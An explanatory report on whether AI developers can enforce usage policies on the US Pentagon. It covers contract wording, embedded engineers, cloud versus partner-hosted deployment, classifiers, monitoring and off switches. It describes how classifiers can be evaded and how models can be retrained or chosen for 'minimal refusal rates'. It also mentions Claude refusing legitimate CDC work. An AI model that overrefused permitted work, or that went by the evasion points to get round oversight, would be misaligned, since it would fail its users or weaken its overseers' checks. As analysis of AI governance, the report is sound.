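# Can AI developers enforce usage policies once their engineers work inside government customers?

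## What changes when an AI developer's engineers work inside a government agency?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI sell access to their models to governments, companies and private users. Each sale comes with a usage policy, also called an acceptable-use policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the models. In July 2025 all four companies signed agreements with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since that September. At least one of them, OpenAI, has since agreed to place engineers inside the military. Whether this arrangement helps a developer detect violations of its policy and act on them depends on what the engineers are there to do, what they can see, and what the company could do with the knowledge.

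### How a developer enforces its policy on ordinary customers

A usage policy is a private rule that customers accept as a condition of access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, covers everyone who submits inputs to the company's model, Claude, including through a cloud provider, a reseller or another firm's product. People may not use Claude to develop weapons, operate targeting or fire-control software, or track people without their consent. The ban on tracking extends to "battlefield management". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from using the company's models to develop, procure or use weapons, and require OpenAI's review and approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose.

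Taken literally, these rules would let an army use the companies' AI for little beyond office work. Both companies therefore allow exceptions. Anthropic may agree with "certain governmental customers" on restrictions that fit the customer's mission and legal powers, provided it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, each valid only for the approved partner, use and conditions. So the rules that bind a military customer may differ from those on the company's website, and may be set in a negotiated contract that the public never sees.

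For everyone else, enforcement starts with detection. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers (smaller models that score prompts or answers for signs of a forbidden use), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known forbidden material. Users can also report violations, and staff may review what the software flags.

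Penalties then rise in steps. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* describes a warning as a chance for the user to change course, and says continued violations may lead to permanent deactivation. When a business builds on OpenAI's models, OpenAI can penalise an individual user of that business. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for such businesses, a high-confidence violation leads OpenAI to block that user's identifier, while repeated violations can lead it to cut off the whole organisation's access. OpenAI's customers can appeal. Anthropic reserves the right to warn a customer, or to slow, limit, suspend or terminate the customer's access.

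This monitoring has caught misuse by governments. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI flagged accounts linked to the Chinese government after they asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media conversations. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) mentions state media outlets and government propaganda offices that used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

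But those catches were possible because the offenders used the ordinary commercial service, where the developer could examine their prompts and close their accounts without asking anyone. The developer can't safely assume it will have either ability when the customer is its own government and the work happens on a classified network, a government computer network for secret information that is open only to people with clearance and a need to know.

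### What an embedded engineer does

An embedded engineer is a developer's employee who works inside the customer's organisation to install, adapt and run the system. The industry term is "forward-deployed engineer", which comes from Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose first customers included US intelligence agencies. The usual account is that intelligence analysts could not describe their secret work to an outside vendor well enough to order software for it, so Palantir sent programmers to build it alongside them. AI developers later adopted the role.

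An embedded engineer connects the model to the customer's databases, writes the instructions and tools it runs with, tests its answers on the customer's own material, repairs what breaks, and shows people how to use the result. The engineer also passes complaints and requests to the developer's product teams. After a few months, the engineer may well know more about how one office uses the model than anyone at the developer's headquarters.

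Agencies want a developer's engineers to work inside them because a general-purpose model is of limited use until someone fits it to their systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an unnamed US official who pays for Claude privately and does in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. The official could neither build agents nor connect the model to an inbox on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models. Some of that gap comes from security rules that no engineer can lift. The rest is integration work, and the developer's engineers are an obvious choice to do it.

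OpenAI also presents its embedded engineers as a safeguard against misuse. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post defending its contract for classified work, the company promises cleared engineers "helping the government", with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It also offers the presence of OpenAI personnel as "additional assurance" against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Helping a customer and checking on it are different jobs, and the post does not explain how one group of staff would do both, or which of them would have authority to stop anything.

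### What the released contracts provide

Much of what the public knows about the collaboration comes from documents The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. They cover the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making.

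All four agreements contain a provision for the Pentagon and the companies to share information with each other. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform, case studies, and where they expect the technology to go. Google also agreed to inform the Pentagon about the AI tactics of US adversaries and to lead seminars on responsible AI.

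Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to join tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss and play out a simulated crisis or operation. The companies also committed to "risk forecasting", or predicting what could go wrong with their future models. The stated aim of the exchange is the "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

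None of this enforces usage policies, but it does affect enforcement. A company that receives mission briefings has a better idea of what its model is used for than one that only sees prompts, but it also becomes a participant. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge research fellow who studies military uses of machine learning, told The Intercept that the documents cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the Pentagon. That goes further than the documents support, since one contract can include both close collaboration and firm limits. It is easier to accept her observation that the labs' personnel are far more closely integrated into military AI development than outsiders had understood.

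The clause on embedded engineers appears in an amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February 2026. OpenAI's staff are to help government employees install and use the system, and the Pentagon can send these staff to "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components". A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services, usually across a region. Central Command, for example, runs US operations in the Middle East. Service components are the Army, Navy and other elements assigned to such a command, and theatre components are the forces organised for a particular area of operations. The clause therefore allows the Pentagon to post OpenAI's staff close to the planning and conduct of military operations.

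The same amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out in full. It may or may not contain the inspection powers that OpenAI hinted at in its public post. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so this is weak evidence that they have no such terms. For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell from this release whether Google or xAI agreed to embed engineers on similar terms.

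### How a model reaches an agency

The route by which a model arrives settles who runs the software around it, and so who is in a position to watch.

A developer can serve the model from the cloud and keep control of the system around it. OpenAI says that under its Pentagon agreement, the model stays on servers, OpenAI runs the safety stack (the refusal training, filters and monitoring for a deployed model), and no copy goes onto "edge devices", which would include the computer aboard a drone.

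An agency can also get a model through a partner's product. Military analysts used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence through the Maven Smart System, a data platform that Palantir operates. Anthropic's standard policy covers the end users of products that integrate Claude, so on paper it applied to these analysts. But Palantir was the intermediary, with its own contract and relationship with the customer.

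The Pentagon also runs its own platform, GenAI.mil, which handles sensitive but unclassified data. It unveiled the platform in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026.

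More than one of these routes can lead to classified networks. OpenAI's agreement is for cloud deployment in classified environments, and the Pentagon counts Maven among its classified workloads. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he heads, was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. What a developer can still observe once its model runs there depends on the technical setup.

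### From the July 2025 agreements to December 2026

The dates of the dispute with Anthropic come from a federal appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

- July 2025: the Pentagon signs its agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the Pentagon to write an any-lawful-use clause into its AI contracts. Such a clause lets the government use the model for every purpose the law allows.
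- 24 to 27 February: Hegseth gives Anthropic until the 27th to accept the clause. Anthropic refuses on the 26th and keeps two red lines, meaning uses it will not permit on any terms: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI reaches its own agreement for classified work on the 27th.
- 3 to 6 March: Hegseth makes a supply-chain-risk designation against Anthropic, a formal finding that excludes a supplier from certain government systems on security grounds. The Pentagon's chief information officer then orders the company's products out within 180 days.
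- Spring: Google and xAI also agree to put their tools on classified networks, and in May the Pentagon concludes agreements with other firms.
- 25 September: the appeals court upholds Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one. A month earlier, a district judge in a parallel case had ruled for the company.

Removing Anthropic's tools took longer than the 180 days the order allowed. Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September, after the deadline, that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months before. The Pentagon had stopped using the tools by early October, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, reported that Palantir's technology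 chief, Shyam Sankar, confirmed this on CBS and added that the change had not disrupted operations. Palantir sells the Maven platform, so his claim about disruption deserves some caution.

The Pentagon kept using Claude for about seven months after declaring its developer a security risk. In March, Central Command used the model in the bombing of Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited by The Intercept. An agency that has built a model into its systems cannot drop it immediately, which gives the developer some leverage. But Michael concluded from the episode that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon should have several. It now has access to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, so it has less to fear from any one company's withdrawal.

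As of December 2026, OpenAI is one of the main suppliers. In July it published national security principles, which have been part of its usage policy since 20 November. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) states that the principles also apply to its existing Pentagon work. When Michael spoke in September, the Pentagon was still demanding "all lawful purposes".

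### Four questions about enforcement

Whether a developer can enforce its policy on a customer like this depends on the answers to four questions. If any answer is "no", the policy will go unenforced.

1. Is the rule clear? OpenAI's public red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it published forbids this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. An engineer and an official could each rely on one of those sentences and disagree about the same system.

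2. Can the developer see a breach? A reporter asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Amodei did not know. In its July principles OpenAI accepts that in highly sensitive settings its visibility "may appropriately be limited". An embedded engineer might notice what remote monitoring misses, but only in the office where that engineer happens to work.

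3. Can the person who sees a breach report it? Someone who comes across a forbidden use on a classified network may not describe it to a colleague who lacks the clearance and the need to know. That colleague may be the very executive who would have to decide what to do.

4. Can the developer punish a breach? OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, as with any customer that violates terms, and its principles allow it to narrow, suspend or end a partnership. Anthropic did no more than refuse a clause, and the Pentagon shut it out. A developer that switched off a model in the middle of a military operation could hardly count on milder treatment.

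## What do the contracts allow and forbid?

No complete agreement between the Pentagon and an AI developer is public. OpenAI has published several paragraphs of its contract, a court order describes Anthropic's terms, and journalists have quoted a sentence from Google's agreement. The known terms differ in what they forbid and in what a developer would have to show to prove a breach.

### The any-lawful-use memo

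Hegseth ordered the addition of any-lawful-use clauses in an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. His order applied to "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, when the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, it had already told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction, for contractors and subcontractors as well as for the Pentagon itself.

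A usage policy matters most where it forbids something legal. An any-lawful-use clause with no added restrictions removes those prohibitions, so the developer can object only to illegal uses. It would have to argue about the law with a customer whose own lawyers may already have approved the use.

The Pentagon defends the clause by arguing that suppliers should not decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Some critics of military AI share part of this worry. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to private companies making wartime decisions that are the state's responsibility. Amodei responded to the Pentagon's argument by saying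 that Anthropic accepted the military's authority over military decisions and would help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

### Anthropic's two prohibitions

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. By January 2026, the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as they always had. The District Court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

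The court treated these facts as undisputed, though they come largely from Anthropic's own declarations. The litigation since then has been about the supply-chain-risk designation, not what the policy forbade. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company sought a rehearing in October.

The court's summary of the policy gives no threshold for "mass" surveillance, and neither does US law. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard legal term. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it restricted this use because existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could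 be grave.

Mowshowitz, who draws on public and private sources, describes two disputes over the wording of a new contract. The Pentagon offered to retain the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought this would let the Pentagon decide that no override was appropriate. Late in the talks, the Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of the phrase but insisted on analysing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. Outsiders can't check his private sources. He also writes that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries, which seems to conflict with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. But if he is right about the talks, the deal failed over data that the government can lawfully buy.

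Anthropic may also have offered exceptions to its own red lines. According to Michael, the company's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for one, which he presented as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any operational limits beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account of the offer is accurate, he had a point, because a company executive would have decided by phone whether an operation could go ahead, whereas commanders can at least plan around a flat prohibition.

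### OpenAI's wording in February and March

OpenAI's February text lets the Pentagon use the company's system for "all lawful purposes" and lists exceptions, most of which refer to existing law or policy.

The rule that the system may not "independently direct" autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it can influence how much this rule forbids. The ban on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already need a human's approval under the same authorities. The contract also cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing of such systems before deployment. A weapon could pass those tests and still operate without human control.

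OpenAI argues that its cloud-only deployment closes this gap, because a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic gave that argument little weight because it expected any such use of a model to run through the cloud.

On surveillance, the February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". "Unconstrained" is a weak word because almost any internal rule, such as requiring a supervisor's sign-off, is a constraint. "Private information" left another gap. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the Pentagon could still have used location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers.

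After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Michael to rework the contract. Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on new language but not yet signed it. OpenAI published the language on 2 March. It bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. It also includes the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of such people, including with commercially acquired data. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services.

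This is a real improvement, but a determined lawyer could still find ways around it because "intentionally" and "deliberate" make the user's purpose part of the test. An analyst looking for a foreign agent's contacts might collect information about thousands of Americans and call it incidental. The developer would then have to show what the analyst was trying to do, which may not be clear from the prompt.

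"Consistent with applicable laws" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that the ban agrees with the law, or it may limit the ban to what the law already forbids. The mention of commercial data supports the first reading, which makes the ban broader. Brad Carson, a former congressman and Army general counsel quoted by Mowshowitz, says that current law lets intelligence agencies analyse commercially available data on Americans, so a ban on doing so would have no effect unless it went beyond current law.

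Carson thinks the March language helps if the Pentagon applies it in good faith. To show how it might fail, he argues as an "evil" Pentagon general counsel would. The contract cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), under which, he says, "surveillance" means intercepting communications, so sorting through purchased records would not count. He argues that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply persistence, so a single search for everyone who had a certain phone near a certain street on one day would be neither.

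His argument about "surveillance" is hard to reconcile with the contract's explicit mention of commercial data. The argument about single searches is stronger, because the published text does not specify how long or how often someone must watch a person before the watching counts as monitoring.

### Does the contract fix today's law in place?

OpenAI claims that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must therefore meet current standards even if it or Congress later relaxes them. The published language only partly supports this claim. The reference to Directive 3000.09 is dated 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. The references to the Fourth Amendment, FISA and the other surveillance authorities include nothing about later amendments, and the general permission covers whatever is consistent with "applicable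 law", which would ordinarily mean the law at the time of use. Mowshowitz reports that almost all legal opinions on the question reject OpenAI's reading, though he sees a case for that reading of the directive.

Critics such as The Intercept say that the contract permits whatever the government deems lawful, and Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's public statements that the company trusts the Pentagon to decide what is lawful. Altman has said that it is not OpenAI's place to interpret the law, but also that the company would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Pentagon considered them legal. Refusing such orders would seem to require OpenAI to interpret the Constitution.

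The critics are largely right about the February text. The March addition gives OpenAI its own rule to cite, at least on purchased data.

OpenAI also says it retains "full discretion" over its safety stack, which could refuse a request regardless of what the lawyers concluded. The contract language it has published does not grant that discretion. According to Mowshowitz, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that an "all lawful use" clause would legally bar a developer from building its system to refuse lawful requests. He does not claim they were right. If they were, the "all lawful use" permission in OpenAI's contract could limit the safeguards meant to enforce the contract's exceptions.

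### Google and xAI

Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web quotes the clause on the two disputed uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. According to the clause, these are not the system's intended purposes and it "should not" serve them. The clause closes with a condition: "without appropriate human oversight and control".

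"Should not" is weaker than "shall not", the usual way to create a duty in a contract. If the closing condition applies to surveillance as well as to weapons, the sentence permits mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate supervision. The quoted text also doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate.

The rest of the reported terms favour the Pentagon. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites a source who says Google has no veto over how the government uses the model. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". These accounts rely largely on reporting by The Information, and the full contract is classified,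 so it may contain a firmer clause.

The wording of xAI's terms does not appear to be public, but Tom's Hardware groups the company with OpenAI and Google as having granted the Pentagon broad classified access.

### "Minimal refusal rates" and the blacked-out section

A developer can keep a prohibition in its contract while supplying a model that rarely refuses anything. Through a lawsuit, The Intercept obtained a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, under which the company would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defined these as models that are for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept, a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicated that OpenAI had accepted the contents of P00003.

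OpenAI says it never agreed to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon's spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower because it would also be true if a version the parties later replaced had contained the phrase.

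A Justice Department attorney first confirmed that P00003 was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the attorney told the outlet to disregard that answer. Days after that, the attorney said P00003 was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. The Intercept had requested only executed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft.

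So the Pentagon asked for such a model, but it is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to supply one. The amendment of 27 February has the same "Mission Models" heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

Khlaaf takes "minimal refusal" to mean few or no safeguards. It may have a more innocent meaning, since agencies with legitimate but sensitive work have good reason to want fewer refusals. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The released text does not specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

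The blacked-out "System Oversight" section of the same amendment might answer some of these questions, but its heading doesn't indicate who oversees whom. The section could give OpenAI an audit right, which is a contractual right to inspect records or systems to check that the Pentagon follows the terms. It could equally let the Pentagon inspect OpenAI. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent Google and xAI documents.

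### The clause for purchases through the General Services Administration

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, proposed an AI clause that went further than the Pentagon's memo. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the clause, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and the clause would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms. Vendors would not have had to retrain their models, so they might have had to remove a separate filter but not a refusal built into the model itself.

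The draft would also have made breaches hard to investigate. Vendors' staff could have looked at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. Vendors could not have used that data to inform their "business decisions", which arguably include suspending a customer for misuse.

GSA narrowed its proposed clause in June after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that GSA also dropped the ban on refusals.

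GSA has now issued the draft clause as a "class deviation", which let contracting officers use it at once and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the changes since June and mentions no change to the licence's scope. The government may now suspend its use of a model at any time.

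The final GSA clause still takes precedence over vendor policies and terms of service that conflict with it, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the final version a better balance but warned that its requirement for models to prioritise accuracy and objectivity leaves officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

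The clause also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing out of public view. This definition helps determine which information vendors must protect. It would probably cover a log showing that an agency had broken a usage policy.

### One request under each set of terms

Suppose the government lawfully bought a file of phone locations from a data broker, and the file identifies each phone only by a code. An analyst asks a model to work out where each phone is kept overnight, match those addresses to public records and return the owners' names. Many of the owners are Americans.

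| Terms | What the rule covers | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Pentagon policy | Mass surveillance of Americans | The file covers enough Americans to count as "mass" |
| OpenAI, February | Unconstrained monitoring of private information; handling it without a defined foreign intelligence purpose where directives require one | The data counts as "private", and no rule limited the search or the required purpose was missing |
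| OpenAI, March | Deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including with bought data | The analyst meant to identify Americans, and the search counts as one of the three activities |
| Google, as reported | Domestic mass surveillance, perhaps only without appropriate human oversight | The search was "mass" and nobody supervised it properly, if "should not" binds the Pentagon at all |
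| A bare any-lawful-use clause | Illegal uses only | The search broke a law |
| GSA, June wording | Uses outside the purposes and scope of the order | The order was for different work |

Under Anthropic's policy, whether identifying phone owners counts as mass surveillance depends mostly on the number of phones. Naming the owners of forty phones seen near a military base probably would not count, and doing the same for a whole city surely would, but there is no agreed threshold between the two.

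Under OpenAI's March language, even the search involving forty phones could be a breach if the analyst meant to follow Americans. A single search might not count as tracking or monitoring, but asking for an update on the same people's movements every morning would be much harder to defend. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to see the analyst's requests over several weeks, and probably the assignment that led to them.

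OpenAI could prove a breach far more easily if the analyst worked for the NSA. OpenAI says the Pentagon has affirmed that its intelligence agencies will not use the service without a new agreement. If that promise is part of the contract, OpenAI would only need to show who employed the analyst, whatever the phone data contained.

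## What can the developer see and stop once the model is running?

A developer would need to read the analyst's requests to investigate the phone-location search. Whether it can read them depends mostly on who operates the computers that run the model. A developer that runs the service can record prompts, score them and refuse to answer. If it has handed over a finished model, it may not be able to do any of these things, however strict its policy is.

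The table compares three arrangements. The entries for OpenAI are based on the company's own description of its agreement, and the entries for Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security users, are based on a court's findings.

| Arrangement | Prompts and logs | Classifier settings | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run cloud (OpenAI's Pentagon agreement) | On classified servers; public terms do not specify which OpenAI staff may read them | OpenAI | OpenAI, if it runs the service as described |
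| Partner-hosted classified network (Claude Gov) | The Pentagon and its contractors; Anthropic sees neither prompts nor risk scores | No classifier that can block anything | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| Local device | Whoever controls the device | Whoever controls the device | Whoever controls the device |

### A cloud service that the developer runs

In a cloud deployment, users send prompts over a network to a model on a server. A classifier can score each prompt before the model answers, or score the answer before the user receives it. If the score passes a threshold, the system can block the exchange or let it through and raise an alert. A lower threshold catches more forbidden requests but also interrupts more legitimate work, so whoever sets the threshold decides how strictly the policy is enforced.

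OpenAI says that control of this software will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by "running and updating classifiers". Updating is valuable because when users find wording that gets past a classifier, its operator can change the classifier without retraining the model.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* notes that a cloud service is also easier to switch off, but that cloud networks could run automated decision-making systems too.

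OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's general methods. Blocking can work the same way on a classified cloud as it does for ordinary customers, because software does it. Monitoring is harder to transfer because a person eventually has to read the flagged prompt, and on a classified cloud that person needs a clearance.

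OpenAI made its claim about verification before the details were settled. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said in early March that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The two sides had given themselves three months to work out open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms. The February post therefore described planned safeguards and is weak evidence of what OpenAI now operates.

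Altman's remarks to staff that week suggest how he understood the division of authority. He told them that they had no say over whether a particular strike or invasion was good, according to a source quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems* reports that he hoped OpenAI's technical lead would keep the government interested, even if its "safety stack annoys them". Marketing Edge, a less established outlet, cites people familiar with the meeting as saying that the military would not force OpenAI to override a model's refusal.

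If these second-hand accounts are right, OpenAI can refuse a type of request but cannot object to an operation. That could be enough to enforce a rule against mass surveillance, if the safety stack can detect mass surveillance from the requests it receives.

### Claude Gov on a partner's classified network

Much more is public about Anthropic's arrangement, because the company sued the government over its supply-chain-risk designation. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In its August 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared these models with the commercial version of Claude, which has three layers of protection:

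- Training, which makes Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably.
- Safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.
- The usage policy.

Claude Gov keeps only part of this. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene or affect how the model behaves. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. Its role is limited to supplying the model to the Pentagon or a primary defence contractor.

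Once deployed, Claude does not learn or change with use. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The company also cannot send out a correction as a software maker would, because changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one. Before any replacement goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test its security and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests.

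For these reasons the District Court called the usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit".

Anthropic had an interest in this finding, and most of the technical facts come from its own declaration. Michael, the under secretary, had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Having less control over the model weakened his case. In a parallel case, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which Axios' *Anthropic* appears to summarise, likewise argued that the company had no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch".

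But the Pentagon, which had access to the systems and every reason to contradict this account, offered no evidence against it. The court noted that the government had backed away from its claim of backdoor access. The findings are therefore about as reliable as public evidence on a classified system is likely to be. They cover Anthropic's models on its partners' platforms and do not establish how OpenAI's service works.

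Without a technical way to see how its model was used, Anthropic could still ask its partners, but even that proved risky. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor that supported the Pentagon, had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael's memorandum still listed the incident among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk.

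### Refusals that travel with the model

A developer can still influence a model it can no longer reach, because the model keeps the refusals it was trained to make. Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 show that these can restrict a government customer. The agency was using commercial Claude, not a Claude Gov version adapted for government work. Nobody at Anthropic had to read the agency's prompts or decide to block them.

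Training, real-time safeguards or both could have caused the refusals in the CDC case, since commercial Claude has both and the District Court did not specify which was responsible. The refusals also stopped legitimate work, which shows a drawback of imprecise limits.

A military customer can avoid trained refusals by choosing a different model. The Pentagon tests each new version before approving it, so it would probably notice frequent refusals and could reject the model or ask for changes. The Intercept revealed that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", although OpenAI denies agreeing to them. Trained refusals are therefore most useful against requests that the customer would be embarrassed to defend or that its testers never thought to try.

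### A model on a local device

When a model runs on a local device, such as a computer aboard a drone or in a field headquarters, the customer holds all the model's files. The device may have no outside connection, and it keeps a log only if someone configures it to. The developer could include a classifier, but the customer could remove it. A customer with enough expertise could also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. The developer could stop supplying new versions, but the old one would keep working.

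OpenAI's commitment to keep its models off such devices covers the deployment in its current contract, so a later agreement could change it. Autonomous weapons that run AI on board already exist. The Intercept cites an August New York Times report on fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software on Nvidia chips, but does not link them to a model from any of the four developers.

Anthropic cannot watch Claude Gov or turn it off on a partner's network, so the company's position is much the same as if the model ran on a local device. The main difference is that a partner and a cloud provider run the system around Claude Gov and may keep records of its use, which an investigator could request.

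### Who reads the alerts?

A monitor is useful only if someone reads its alerts and can act on them. Claude Gov's monitor recorded scores, but the court did not say who, if anyone, reviewed them. The Pentagon or its contractors may have, in which case the customer or its supplier was checking the customer's compliance with Anthropic's policy.

OpenAI says its cleared safety and alignment researchers help "improve systems over time", which sounds more like research than investigation. The company has not published whether these researchers receive alerts as they occur, whether they may read the prompts that triggered them, or whether they must tell the Pentagon before telling their own managers.

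The question will become harder as the models move to more secret networks. Harper's (2026) article *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* quotes James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, on plans to put frontier models on the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which restrict information to people approved for each one. Each step reduces the number of OpenAI employees who could lawfully read an alert, possibly to none in the most restricted programmes.

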